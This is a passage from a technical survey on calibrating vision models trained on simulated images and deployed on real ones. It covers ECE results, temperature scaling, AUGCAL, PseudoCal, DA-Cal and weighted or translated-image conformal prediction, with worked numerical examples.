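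Changes to the training images removed much of this error. Random shifts in brightness, contrast and hue cut the ECE on Cityscapes to 6.5%, and restyling about half of the training images to look like paintings cut it to 5.06%. Averaging the outputs of five networks cut it to 1.1%, compared with 6.08% for the five networks individually. But averaging raised the ECE on GTA frames from 0.21% to 1.02%. Averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree, which reduces the error if each network is overconfident but increases it if each is already well calibrated. A test on held-out GTA frames would therefore have made averaging look harmful, even though it gave the lowest ECE on Cityscapes.

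*DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. It computes the ECE for each class and averages the results, so riders and trains count as much as road. Networks trained only on GTA frames had an ECE of 18% to 29% on Cityscapes, depending on the architecture. Networks trained on SYNTHIA, a smaller set of rendered street scenes, had an ECE of 24% to 36%. The same architectures trained on labelled Cityscapes frames had an ECE of 6% to 9%.

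For object detectors, calibration error is often measured as D-ECE, which compares a detector's confidence with its precision, the share of its boxes that have the right class and overlap an object well enough. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan, 2023) reports D-ECE for two detectors trained to find cars in Sim10K, a set of 10,000 rendered images. FCOS had a D-ECE of 9.51% on the real images in Cityscapes, lower than its 12.90% on Sim10K. Deformable DETR had 7.28% on Cityscapes and 7.51% on Sim10K.

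These detectors had still become much worse. Their average precision, a score out of 100 that also penalises missed objects, fell from 87 to 45 and from 90 to 50. Like coverage among detected signals, D-ECE counts only the boxes a detector outputs, so missed cars do not raise it.

### Adaptation and confident mistakes

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on labelled simulated images and unlabelled real ones. It usually makes the network much more accurate on real images, but two common forms also raise its confidence. Entropy minimisation penalises spread-out probabilities on real images, which rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. In self-training, a "teacher" copy of the network labels each real pixel with its most likely class, and the network then trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were correct, so wrong ones make it more confident in its mistakes.

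Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that the adaptation methods with the best accuracy on Cityscapes were also the most confident when wrong. With one architecture, a network adapted by entropy minimisation scored 47.8 for overlap between predicted and true regions, and its average confidence on wrong pixels was 75.8%. HRDA, a self-training method, scored 64.1, with 86.5% confidence on wrong pixels. Both used MIC, an add-on that hides patches of a real image and trains the network to give the same answers as for the whole image.

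The better adaptation method, HRDA, was still better calibrated overall than entropy minimisation. Its ECE was 3.52% against 4.93%, because it made fewer mistakes. Its confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better, reaching 63.2 against 48.9 on a scale where random ordering gets 0 and perfect ordering gets 100. Keeping an old confidence threshold after a better adaptation is risky, however, because a larger share of the remaining mistakes will probably pass it.

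Poor confidence scores also make self-training less effective, because many methods use them to decide which pseudo-labels to keep. *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of selecting pseudo-labels when adapting a Sim10K detector to Cityscapes. Keeping the most confident boxes raised average precision from 38.0 to 43.2. The other method ran the detector ten times with random parts of it switched off and kept the boxes that recurred in at least half of the runs with sufficient average confidence, which raised average precision to 49.5.

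### Temperature scaling fitted in simulation

The easiest correction is to fit the temperature T on held-out simulated images, using no real data, and then apply it to real images. Published results on this method conflict.

Li and colleagues fitted a single temperature on simulated frames and tested it on four adaptation methods, each trained once from GTA and once from SYNTHIA. It lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on Cityscapes in all eight cases. With MIC, the ECE fell from 10.4% to 7.9% for GTA and from 16.7% to 13.6% for SYNTHIA. Letting the temperature vary from pixel to pixel, while still fitting it on simulated frames, lowered the ECE further, to 7.4% and 13.0%.

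Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the opposite on VisDA, a benchmark in which a classifier learns 12 kinds of object from rendered images and is tested on real photographs. They trained on 80% of the rendered images and fitted the temperature on the held-out 20%. Temperature scaling raised the ECE on real photographs from 7.24% to 8.01% for a network trained with AUGCAL, their own method. It also raised the ECE of a network trained without AUGCAL, to 8.19%. Fitting that network's temperature on distorted versions of the held-out images gave an even higher ECE of 8.54%.

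Temperature scaling has worsened calibration in detectors too. Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023) report in *Cal-DETR* that it raised the D-ECE of a detector trained on Sim10K from 7.3% to 10.5% on BDD100K, a set of real driving images. It also raised the D-ECE on Sim10K itself, from 10.3% to 15.7%, so the sim-to-real shift cannot be the only cause. The temperature is chosen to maximise the likelihood of the labels, which may not minimise D-ECE, the gap between confidence and precision over the boxes. Pathiraja and colleagues also found that temperature scaling worsened the calibration of FCOS on Cityscapes, and they suggest that a single temperature cannot suit all of the detector's output maps.

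For classifiers and segmentation networks, whether a temperature T fitted on simulated images improves calibration on real images depends mostly on whether the confidence errors have the same direction in both. If the network is overconfident in simulation, T is above 1 and lowers confidence on all images, which helps if the network is also overconfident on real images. If the network is underconfident in simulation, T is below 1 and raises confidence, which makes any overconfidence on real images worse.

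Suppose a two-class model assigns 95% confidence to every answer on simulated images and 93% to every answer on real ones. It is right on 88% of the real images. The table shows what happens for two accuracies on simulated images.

| | 99% accuracy in simulation | 90% accuracy in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | 0.64 | 1.34 |
| Confidence on real images, before | 93% | 93% |
| Confidence on real images, after | 98.3% | 87.3% |
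| Gap to real accuracy, before | 5 points | 5 points |
| Gap to real accuracy, after | 10.3 points | 0.7 points |

Before the correction, the model behaves the same way on real images in both columns, yet the correction doubles the error in one column and almost removes it in the other.

VisDA fits the left-hand column. Temperature scaling raised the AUGCAL network's average confidence on its mistakes from 87.6% to 92.8%. Scaling does not change which answers are wrong, so T must have been below 1. Street scenes probably fit the right-hand column, because a segmentation network makes errors at object edges and on small objects even in simulated frames.

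The adaptation method may contribute to the difference. All four methods in Li and colleagues' tests use self-training, which trains a network on its own answers and pushes its confidence up. The VisDA network used adversarial training, which makes the features of simulated and real images hard to tell apart. Adversarial training does not train on the network's own answers in the same way, although the network's MIC add-on does. Neither study repeated its temperature test with the other's adaptation method, so the size of this effect is unknown.

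Whether a correction appears to help can also depend on how the ECE is computed. Suppose that 95% of pixels are road, with 99% confidence and 99% accuracy, and 5% are riders, with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy. The plain ECE is 1.5%, and the average over the two classes is 15%. In a two-class model, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the confidences to 95.5% and 81.2%. The plain ECE rises to 4.4% because road is now underconfident, while the class average falls to 12.3%.

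Published figures differ by a similar factor. Li and colleagues report an ECE of 10.4% for MIC on Cityscapes, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues report 2.86% for HRDA with MIC, although the two networks have nearly equal overlap scores (75.5 and 75.6). Li and colleagues average the ECE over classes, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute it per image and then average. Class averaging may therefore have made temperature scaling look better on street scenes than a plain ECE would. On VisDA, the direction of the temperature is enough to explain why temperature scaling did harm.

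Without real labels, an engineer can still check whether a temperature fitted on simulated images will raise or lower confidence on real ones. A temperature below 1 will raise confidence on every real image, which is a reason to leave the scores alone unless there is evidence that the model is underconfident on real images.

### Weighting simulated images by their likeness to real ones

Unlabelled real images make it possible to favour the simulated images that most resemble them. Suppose that the shift is a pure covariate shift, and let w(x) be the density ratio, which says how much more likely an image x is among real images than among simulated ones. (Conformal prediction uses the same ratios to restore coverage.) For any loss L that has a value for each labelled image, the average over real images is then a weighted average over simulated ones:

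E_real[L] = E_sim[w · L]

The engineer can fit the temperature by minimising the right-hand side, which needs no labels for real images. Earlier methods estimate w by training a second classifier to tell simulated features from real ones. If that classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an image an 80% chance of being real, the image's weight w is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use this identity to split the error on real images into two parts. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the weights from the loss, and the rule that a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean turns the product into a sum:

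E_real[L] ≤ √(E_sim[w²] · E_sim[L²]) ≤ ½ E_sim[w²] + ½ E_sim[L²]

Here L is a non-negative calibration loss. The second term depends only on labelled simulated images, so training can shrink it. The first term is half the exponential of the order-2 Rényi divergence between the simulated and real image distributions, which measures how far apart they are. A network that is well calibrated in simulation can therefore still have a large calibration error on real images if they differ enough from the simulated ones.

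The sum shows where error can come from, but it cannot be used to prove that the error is small. The weights average 1 over simulated images, so their squares average at least 1 and the sum is at least 0.5, even if the simulator is perfect. The product in the middle is a tighter bound. If E_sim[w²] is 4 and the root-mean-square loss in simulation is 0.05, the product is 0.1 and the sum is about 2.

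The derivation also assumes that calibration loss can be computed separately for each image. This is true of negative log-likelihood, which temperature scaling minimises. The identity does not directly apply to ECE, because ECE compares averages over many predictions.

The average squared weight, E_sim[w²], also determines how noisy the weighted fit is. A weighted fit on n held-out images is roughly as reliable as an unweighted fit on n/E_sim[w²] images. For example, if 10,000 images have an average squared weight of 200, the fit is about as reliable as an unweighted fit on 50 images. When the second classifier can nearly always distinguish simulated images from real ones, a few simulated images receive almost all the weight.

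Segmentation adds another difficulty because these methods assign one weight to a whole image, while the shift can vary between regions and classes within it, as Li and colleagues point out. For example, the road in a rendered frame may look realistic while the trees do not.

### AUGCAL

AUGCAL is designed to reduce both terms of the sum during training. It makes two changes to an existing adaptation method, so it too needs unlabelled real images.

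1. It replaces the simulated images with strongly distorted versions that lie closer to the real images, and computes the usual training losses on those.
2. It adds a loss equal to the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence on the distorted images. If 30 of 32 images in a batch are right and the average confidence is 98%, this loss is |0.9375 − 0.98| = 0.0425.

The main distortion, PASTA, uses the Fourier transform to represent an image as waves of different frequencies. It multiplies the strength of each wave by a random number that averages 1, with a standard deviation that rises from 0.25 for the lowest frequencies to about 9 for the highest. It does not move the waves, so the image keeps its layout while its fine texture, where renderers often differ from cameras, changes greatly.

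Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked the first change by measuring the distance between the features of simulated and real images. PASTA reduced this distance by 13% on VisDA and by 10% between GTA and Cityscapes, so most of it remained. The table gives the effect of the whole method on real images. Accuracy is the overlap score for Cityscapes and the class-averaged percentage of correct answers for VisDA.

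| Test | Adaptation method | Network | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA to Cityscapes | EntMin + MIC | DAFormer | 5.34% | 3.43% | 65.7 | 70.3 |
| GTA to Cityscapes | HRDA + MIC | DAFormer | 2.86% | 2.45% | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| GTA to Cityscapes | EntMin + MIC | DeepLabv2 | 4.93% | 3.21% | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| GTA to Cityscapes | HRDA + MIC | DeepLabv2 | 3.52% | 2.55% | 64.1 | 64.0 |
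| VisDA | SDAT + MIC | ViT-B | 7.67% | 6.84% | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| VisDA | SDAT + MIC | ResNet-101 | 14.32% | 11.89% | 81.0 | 84.3 |

EntMin is entropy minimisation, and SDAT is the adversarial method mentioned above. The ECE fell in every row, and accuracy fell little or not at all. Each row on its own is weaker evidence. On VisDA with the ViT-B network, the standard errors over three training runs are 0.49 and 0.10 points, so a drop of 0.83 points could be partly luck. On Cityscapes, the standard errors reflect variation between images but not between training runs.

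Distorting the training images and adding the extra loss work better together than either does alone. With entropy minimisation and the DAFormer network, the score for separating right answers from wrong ones was 45.9. Distortion alone raised it to 48.1, the extra loss alone to 52.5, and both to 62.7. One likely reason is that a network gets almost every undistorted training image right, so the extra loss rewards nearly full confidence. Distortion causes mistakes, so average confidence has to fall to match the lower accuracy. However, the loss compares average confidence with accuracy only over a whole batch, so overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. In this same test, average confidence on mistakes was still 82.8%.

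AUGCAL also has settings that are hard to choose without real labels. RandAugment, an alternative to PASTA, chains random changes in contrast, brightness and similar properties. With entropy minimisation it gave a lower ECE than PASTA (2.34% against 3.43%), but with HRDA it gave a higher one (2.77% against 2.45%). The measured distances for GTA were almost identical for the two distortions, so they would not have predicted this. Putting too much weight on the extra loss makes the network much less accurate. At 100 times the recommended weight, the overlap score with HRDA fell from 75.9 to 31.0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared these options on labelled Cityscapes frames and advise keeping the weight below 5.

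Two related training methods for detectors use only labelled simulated images. Pathiraja and colleagues run the detector several times with random parts switched off to get an average confidence and a measure of certainty for each box. An extra loss ties confidence and certainty to how often each class occurs, and ties certainty about a box's position to how well the box overlaps the object. On Cityscapes, this cut the D-ECE of an FCOS detector trained on Sim10K from 9.51% to 6.60%, and that of Deformable DETR from 7.28% to 6.79%.

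*Cal-DETR* measures uncertainty with less computation. Detectors of the DETR family refine their predictions over several layers, and Munir and colleagues shrink a logit if it varies a lot from layer to layer. They also blend each object's logits with the average for all objects in the batch, and soften the labels to match. The D-ECE fell from 10.3% to 6.2% on the simulated images of Sim10K, but only from 7.3% to 6.3% on the real images of BDD100K.

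### PseudoCal

Temperature scaling would work well on real images if they had labels. PseudoCal, which Hu and colleagues published in 2024, creates a labelled substitute for real images. It blends pairs of them in a fixed proportion, a technique called mixup, and uses the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. A blend of a car and a bus is harder to classify than either image, so the model makes errors on the blends, and PseudoCal fits the temperature to those errors. This approach depends on the assumption that the model errs on blends about as often, and with about as much confidence, as on real images.

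Li and colleagues adapted PseudoCal to segmentation by applying it to pixels. It beat source temperature, a temperature fitted on simulated frames, in all eight of their tests from GTA and SYNTHIA. With MIC, PseudoCal gave an ECE of 6.0% for GTA and 12.3% for SYNTHIA, compared with 7.9% and 13.6% for source temperature.

PseudoCal's weak point is its substitute labels. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that adapted networks can label pavement as "road" with very high confidence. PseudoCal counts such answers as correct, so the mistakes that most need lower confidence cannot raise the temperature.

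### DA-Cal

A single temperature applies the same correction to the middle of a road and the blurred edge of a cyclist. DA-Cal, which Li and colleagues introduced in February 2026, trains a small extra network to choose a temperature for each pixel. The network has three convolutional layers and takes the image and the logits as input. Because the real images have no labels, Li and colleagues judge its temperatures by whether they improve self-training.

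Each training step involves the segmentation network (the student), its slowly changing teacher copy and the temperature network:

1. The teacher computes logits for a batch of simulated and real images. The temperature network chooses a temperature for each pixel, and dividing the logits by these temperatures gives a probability for every class. These probabilities are called soft pseudo-labels.
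2. A temporary copy of the student takes one training step on the soft pseudo-labels.
3. DA-Cal tests the temporary copy on mixed images, made by pasting half of the classes in a simulated frame onto a real one. The pasted pixels have true labels. The real pixels have hard pseudo-labels, which name only the teacher's top class.
4. The temperature network changes in the direction that would have lowered the copy's loss in that test. DA-Cal then discards the copy.
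5. The actual student trains on simulated images and on a second set of mixed images, which contain the other half of the classes. On real pixels it uses both hard pseudo-labels and soft ones with the new temperatures. The teacher then moves slightly towards the student.

This is a two-level optimisation. If θ stands for the student's parameters and ψ for those of the temperature network, steps 2 and 4 are

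θ′ = θ − a · ∇_θ L_soft(θ, ψ)

ψ ← ψ − b · ∇_ψ L_mixed(θ′)

where a and b are step sizes. The second line works because θ′ depends on ψ: different temperatures would have given different soft labels, and so a different copy. To limit the cost, the temporary copy updates only its final layers. Even so, training time for one adaptation method rose from 16.2 to 22.5 hours.

The table shows the class-averaged ECE on Cityscapes for an older adaptation method, DACS, and for MIC.

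| Correction | GTA, DACS | GTA, MIC | SYNTHIA, DACS | SYNTHIA, MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 10.4% | 27.3% | 16.7% |
| Source temperature | 18.8% | 7.9% | 23.9% | 13.6% |
| Average of three networks | 17.0% | 6.5% | 20.3% | 10.6% |
| PseudoCal | 15.8% | 6.0% | 20.9% | 12.3% |
| DA-Cal | 9.7% | 4.6% | 15.3% | 8.2% |
| None, trained on labelled Cityscapes | 9.3% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 5.9% |

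DA-Cal has the lowest error of the corrections in every column. With MIC on GTA, its error is also lower than that of the network trained on real labels, but that network had no confidence correction, and a temperature fitted on labelled Cityscapes frames would probably lower its error too. Averaging three networks is simple and also works well. It has lower error than PseudoCal in both SYNTHIA columns, but it requires training and running three networks.

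The comparison also favours DA-Cal because it trains a different network, whereas the temperature methods adjust a finished one. With MIC on GTA, DA-Cal's overlap score was 76.3 instead of 75.5. Part of the calibration gain comes from the soft labels. With DAFormer as the adaptation method, adding soft labels without any temperature lowered the ECE from 12.6% to 10.5%, nearly a third of the full drop to 5.8%. The results don't include the spread between training runs, so it is hard to say how stable the smaller differences are.

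Li and colleagues justify the method with an argument that is not quite correct. They reason that if confidence calibration were perfect, training on soft pseudo-labels would on average equal training on hard ones. When they replaced hard labels with soft ones, the overlap score fell from 68.3 to 61.3, and they conclude that poor calibration was the main cause. But the equality holds for hard labels drawn at random according to the probabilities, whereas self-training always takes the most likely class. For a pixel with a true 70% chance of being road, soft labels train the network toward 70% confidence and hard labels toward 100%, so the two would differ even with perfect calibration. The measured results do not depend on this argument.

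The test in step 3 relies on the teacher's predictions for real pixels, much as PseudoCal relies on the model's. If the teacher consistently calls pavement "road", temperatures that strengthen that mistake can score well. The pasted simulated pixels have true labels, but they counteract this only to the extent that simulated pavement looks like real pavement.

### Generated images of the target conditions

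An image generator can also supply labelled substitutes. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) trained a version of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to draw street scenes that match a given label map. They trained it only on Cityscapes frames, nearly all from clear days, then added phrases such as "in night" or "in snow" to the text prompt. Each label map provides the labels for the image drawn from it, so the engineer can fit a temperature for night driving without any photographs taken at night.

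They fitted temperatures in this way for 40 publicly available segmentation networks and tested them on real images. The ECE fell for more than 90% of the networks in each of fog, rain, snow and night, and for 72.5% on street scenes from India. Temperatures fitted on real images of the same conditions worked better, though even those did not always lower the ECE.

An engineer with one network cannot tell whether it is among the 29 or the other 11. In the weather tests, the networks that were most accurate under the new conditions benefited most, but on the Indian scenes the most accurate networks benefited least.

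All 40 networks were trained on real Cityscapes frames, so these results concern a move from one set of real conditions to another. A network trained in a simulator may err differently on generated images. Training the generator also required labelled real images. Public datasets provide these for street scenes, but a team preparing to approach a satellite may have none.

### Why none of these methods gives a guarantee

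Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 real images 90% confidence. If it is right on 900 of them, its ECE is zero, and if it is right on 600, its ECE is 30%. The real images, the model's outputs and the labeled simulated data are the same in both cases. A method that uses no labels from real images must make the same correction in both, so it will be wrong in at least one.

Ruling out one case requires an assumption about the missing labels, such as covariate shift. This assumption helps only to the extent that the density ratios are accurate, and we cannot test it with unlabelled images. It does not hold for the satellite whose 3D model is 5% too large, where every method in this family could leave the network confident and wrong.

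The published gains are therefore averages over benchmarks where researchers had labels to check them, and a new deployment needs its own check. Under the worst-case margin that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove for a binned ECE, an engineer needs about 15,000 independent labelled predictions to be 95% sure that the true value is no more than two percentage points above the measured one. Two points is about the difference between source temperature and PseudoCal with MIC on GTA. Neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so they cannot be counted as independent predictions.

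## Restoring coverage with unlabelled real images

Coverage falls on real images because the threshold τ comes from simulated scores. An engineer cannot compute scores for unlabelled real images, because each score requires a true label, but can use the images to choose a better threshold. The engineer can give more weight to simulated images that resemble the real ones, translate simulated images into the style of the real ones, or use the model's output on the real images.

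Most of these methods leave the model and the nonconformity score unchanged. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) point out that two methods with the same score and threshold produce identical sets. Such methods therefore differ only in how close their thresholds are to the one that labelled real images would have given.

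### Weighting the simulated scores

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. The method assumes covariate shift and a known density ratio w(x) of real to simulated images.

The derivation starts from a guessing game. Someone shuffles the n calibration examples together with the test example, and a player has to say which one is the test example. If all of them are exchangeable, each has a chance of 1/(n+1). But if n come from a simulator and one from a real camera, an example that is more typical of real images is a better guess. Let p and q be the densities of simulated and real images. If example i is the test example, the joint density contains q(xᵢ) for that image and p for each of the others, which equals w(xᵢ) times the product of p over all n+1 images. That product is the same whichever example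 is the test one, and so are the label probabilities under covariate shift. Both cancel, which leaves

P(example i is the test example) = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁))

The test example has score sᵢ with this probability. If τ is the smallest value at which the scores up to τ have a total probability of at least 1 − α, the true label therefore enters the set with probability at least 1 − α. The test example's own score is unknown, so the method places its share of the probability at infinity. This can only raise τ, so it costs no coverage. For a new image x, τ(x) is the smallest calibration score t for which

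Σ w(xᵢ) over examples with sᵢ ≤ t  ≥  (1 − α) · (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

If no calibration score is large enough, τ is infinite and the set contains every label. With equal weights, the rule reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction.

Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with two groups of inputs whose frequencies change. Day and night frames are a similar case. Suppose the calibration set has 900 rendered day frames and 100 rendered night frames, but half of the real frames are from night. If rendered and real frames otherwise look alike, each day frame gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each night frame 0.5/0.1 = 5. If 95% of day scores and 45% of night scores lie below 0.6, the ordinary threshold is about 0.6, because 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, but coverage on the real frames is only 70%. Weighting raises the threshold until the two shares average 90%, for example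 to 0.85 if 99% of day scores and 81% of night scores lie below that. The guarantee is still an average over all frames, and coverage on night frames in this example is only 81%.

The share at infinity matters when a test image is very unlike the simulated ones. Suppose 1,000 calibration weights sum to 1,000 and the test image has a weight of 150. Its share is 150/1,150, or 13%, so the calibration scores have only 87% of the total weight. At α = 0.1 they need 90%, so τ is infinite and the set contains every label. The same happens for any test weight above 111. Such a set is useless for navigation, but the failure is visible. With a test weight of 50, the share is 4.8% and τ is finite, but it lies at the 94.5% point of the weighted calibration scores instead of the 90% point.

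### Estimating the density ratio

The true w(x) is unknown for camera images, so engineers estimate it from the odds given by a classifier that distinguishes simulated images from real ones. Some confidence corrections estimate it the same way. If the classifier is trained on unequal numbers of simulated and real images, every weight is off by the same factor, which cancels in the inequality above.

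Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data and ran 5,000 random splits with a nominal coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% on average. Weighting by the true density ratio raised this to 90.8%, and weighting by the odds from either a logistic regression or a random forest classifier raised it to 91.0%.

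Coverage varied more from split to split with weighting than it does without a shift, because a few heavily weighted examples determine much of the threshold. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when all the weights are equal. In the day-and-night example it is 1,000²/2,778 = 360, so the 1,000 frames give a threshold about as stable as 360 frames drawn from real operation would. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran ordinary conformal prediction on n_eff calibration points with no shift, the spread in coverage closely matched that of the weighted method.

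### When simulated and real images barely overlap

The wing data suit the method unusually well. They have only five inputs, and the shifted test set is resampled from the same collection of measurements, so the two distributions are sure to overlap. Rendered and real images may hardly overlap. For the SPEED+ satellite images, Dolgov compared the distribution of pixel brightness in renderings and photographs, and found a total variation distance of 0.68 for the diffusely lit lightbox photographs and 0.83 for the sunlamp ones. The distance between the distributions of whole images must be at least as large, because pixel brightness is only one of the features that can distinguish them. For a large calibration set, a distance of 0.83 limits the effective sample size to about 17% of the set, and a classifier that sees the whole image could probably separate renderings from photographs almost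 perfectly. Dolgov suggests weighted conformal prediction as future work but warns that it needs overlap, which a move from simulation to reality lacks.

If the classifier almost always distinguishes simulated images from real ones, simulated images get weights close to zero and real ones get enormous weights. The test image then gets almost all of the probability, and every prediction set contains every label. If the classifier mistakes a few simulated images for real ones, those few largely determine the threshold instead.

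Limiting the weights can hide this problem. In the wing experiment, the random forest sometimes gave a point a probability of 1 of coming from the test distribution, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore restricted the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which keeps the weights between 1/99 and 99. Suppose a classifier separates simulated from real images perfectly, so that each simulated image gets the minimum weight and the real test image gets the maximum. With 1,000 simulated images, the calibration weights sum to about 10, against 99 for the test image, so the set still contains every label. With 100,000, they sum to 1,010, which is enough for a finite threshold, at the 98.8th percentile of the simulated scores. The sets now look normal, but every simulated image has the same weight, so the threshold reflects nothing about how the model behaves on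 real images.

Computing the weights from the network's internal features instead of the pixels can increase the overlap, particularly after unsupervised domain adaptation has made simulated and real features similar. The covariate shift assumption must then hold for the features, which means that inputs with the same features must have the same distribution of labels in simulated and real data. For example, a network that gives a real shadow the features of a simulated antenna violates this assumption, even though the overlap is high.

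The density ratio can also be found another way if a few known variables cause the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if the distribution of some variable z changes but the distribution of inputs at each value of z does not, the density ratio of the inputs equals that of z. For a spacecraft, z might be the distance to the target and the direction of the Sun, which the simulator records and mission planners can predict. This method corrects for a simulator that renders the wrong mix of scenes, but not for errors in how each scene looks, which are the main problem on SPEED+.

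### Allowing for errors in the weights

Coverage also suffers if the estimated weights ŵ are wrong. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, cites a bound by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès, under which the average loss of coverage is at most

½ · E_sim |ŵ(x) − w(x)|

when both sets of weights average 1 over simulated images. If the engineer in the day-and-night example believes that 40% of real frames are from night when the true figure is 50%, the weights are 4 and 0.67 instead of 5 and 0.56, and the bound allows a loss of 10 points. Setting every weight to 1 turns the bound into the total variation distance between simulated and real images, as for ordinary conformal prediction. Since the true w is unknown, the bound cannot certify a given set of weights.

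Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, replace each estimated weight with an interval. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Here it means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data used for calibration, the resulting sets have coverage of at least 1 − α on real images. Ordinary conformal prediction promises 1 − α only on average over calibration sets. Their procedure has four steps:

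1. Train a classifier to separate simulated from real images, and sort the images into ten bins by its odds.
2. Count the simulated and the unlabelled real images in each bin. Confidence intervals for the two shares give a lowest and a highest plausible weight for the bin.
3. For a candidate threshold, assume the worst case. Calibration examples whose sets miss the true label get the highest plausible weight, and the others get the lowest.
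4. Keep each example with probability w/b, where b is the largest plausible weight. With correct weights, the kept examples would be a random sample from the real distribution. Accept the threshold if an upper confidence bound on their miss rate is at most α, and choose the accepted threshold that gives the smallest sets.

One test of the method used DomainNet, which contains images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. The model was trained and calibrated on all six styles, then tested on only one. Another test moved from ImageNet photographs to artificially corrupted versions, using a network adapted on unlabelled corrupted images. The table shows average coverage over 100 trials at a nominal 90%, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. The unweighted sets are also PAC sets, but their construction assumes no shift.

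| Test images | Unweighted | Weighted conformal | Weight intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet photographs | 92.1% (8.7) | 91.3% (7.2) | 93.2% (11.8) |
| DomainNet sketches | 85.8% (13.1) | 88.4% (18.6) | 92.2% (40.3) |
| DomainNet paintings | 84.1% (15.4) | 88.7% (30.0) | 92.4% (52.8) |
| DomainNet infographics | 63.7% (36.4) | 88.6% (165.1) | 92.2% (216.4) |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 87.3% (9.3) | 88.9% (67.0) | 93.9% (35.8) |

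Weighted conformal prediction recovers most of the lost coverage but still falls one or two points short in four of the five rows. Averaging over 100 trials largely rules out unlucky calibration sets as the cause, so the shortfall probably comes from errors in the weights. The intervals correct the shortfall but usually make the sets larger. When Park and colleagues used the classifier's raw odds in step 4, without bins or intervals, every set in the corrupted ImageNet test contained all 1,000 labels.

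The guarantee requires the densities of simulated and real images to be almost constant within each bin. Ensuring this for images would take a number of bins that grows exponentially with the input dimension. Ten bins are a practical shortcut, and no one can check whether they satisfy the assumption. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) includes a variant that estimates the ratio on one part of the data, resamples the other part and then corrects for the estimation error. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately for a finite sample.

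Step 4 also discards data. Suppose, as in Pournaderi's example, that glare appears in 0.05% of rendered frames and an additional 1% of real ones. Glare frames then have a weight of about 21, and the rest about 0.99. Keeping each frame with probability w/21, where w is its weight, leaves only 5% of the calibration set. Pournaderi proves that the weighted threshold uses the data better. The threshold's reliability depends mainly on the average weight over the share α of real images with the largest weights. At α = 0.05 this average is 5.2, so 1,000 frames count as roughly 190 instead of 48. An engineer can then raise the nominal coverage by a computable margin to get a PAC guarantee without random sampling. But the weights must have a known upper limit. If the renderer never produces glare, real frames with glare have no finite weight, and the result does not apply.

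### Calibrating on translated images

Weighting can only choose among the images that the simulator has rendered. Chenni and colleagues change the images instead. An image translator gives each simulated calibration image the appearance of a real photograph, while the satellite should stay where it is in the frame. The original pose label then remains correct, and no one has to label a real image. The procedure is:

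1. Train a translator G on simulated images and unlabelled real ones.
2. Translate each calibration image xᵢ into G(xᵢ) and keep its label yᵢ.
3. Run the unchanged keypoint network on G(xᵢ) and compute the score of yᵢ.
4. Set τ from these scores in the usual way, and apply it to real images without translating them.

Chenni and colleagues compared two translators, which both learn from unpaired images, so no rendering needs a matching photograph. CycleGAN translates the whole image and also learns the reverse translation. Its training penalises any difference between the original image and the image after translation there and back, which encourages it to preserve content. DUNIT also detects objects and translates them separately from the background. They trained each translator once for lightbox and once for sunlamp.

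With translated calibration images, coverage on the real photographs at α = 0.1 was between 92.4% and 93.6%, compared with 80.4% and 66.0% with untranslated ones. The table gives the results for CycleGAN, and those for DUNIT differ by at most half a point. The last column is computed from the others.

| Photographs | α | Coverage | Empty sets | Silent failures | Wrong among non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
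| Lightbox | 0.1 | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Lightbox | 0.2 | 92.8% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Lightbox | 0.3 | 92.1% | 6.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Sunlamp | 0.1 | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Sunlamp | 0.2 | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Sunlamp | 0.3 | 87.9% | 9.0% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

With either translator, silent failures affect at most 3.3% of the photographs. A spacecraft that rejected empty sets and accepted the rest would be wrong at most about 4% of the time, compared with up to 95% for untranslated calibration.

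Coverage barely changes with α, which shows that the translated images do not reproduce the real scores. On lightbox at α = 0.3, about 70% of translated scores lie below the threshold, but 92.1% of real ones do. The total variation distance between the two score distributions is therefore at least about 0.22. Coverage is high because most translated images are harder for the network than most photographs. Chenni and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the sunlamp translators overexpose parts of the satellite, which makes some keypoints difficult to locate. The mismatch raises coverage here rather than lowering it, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it would do so with another camera or target.

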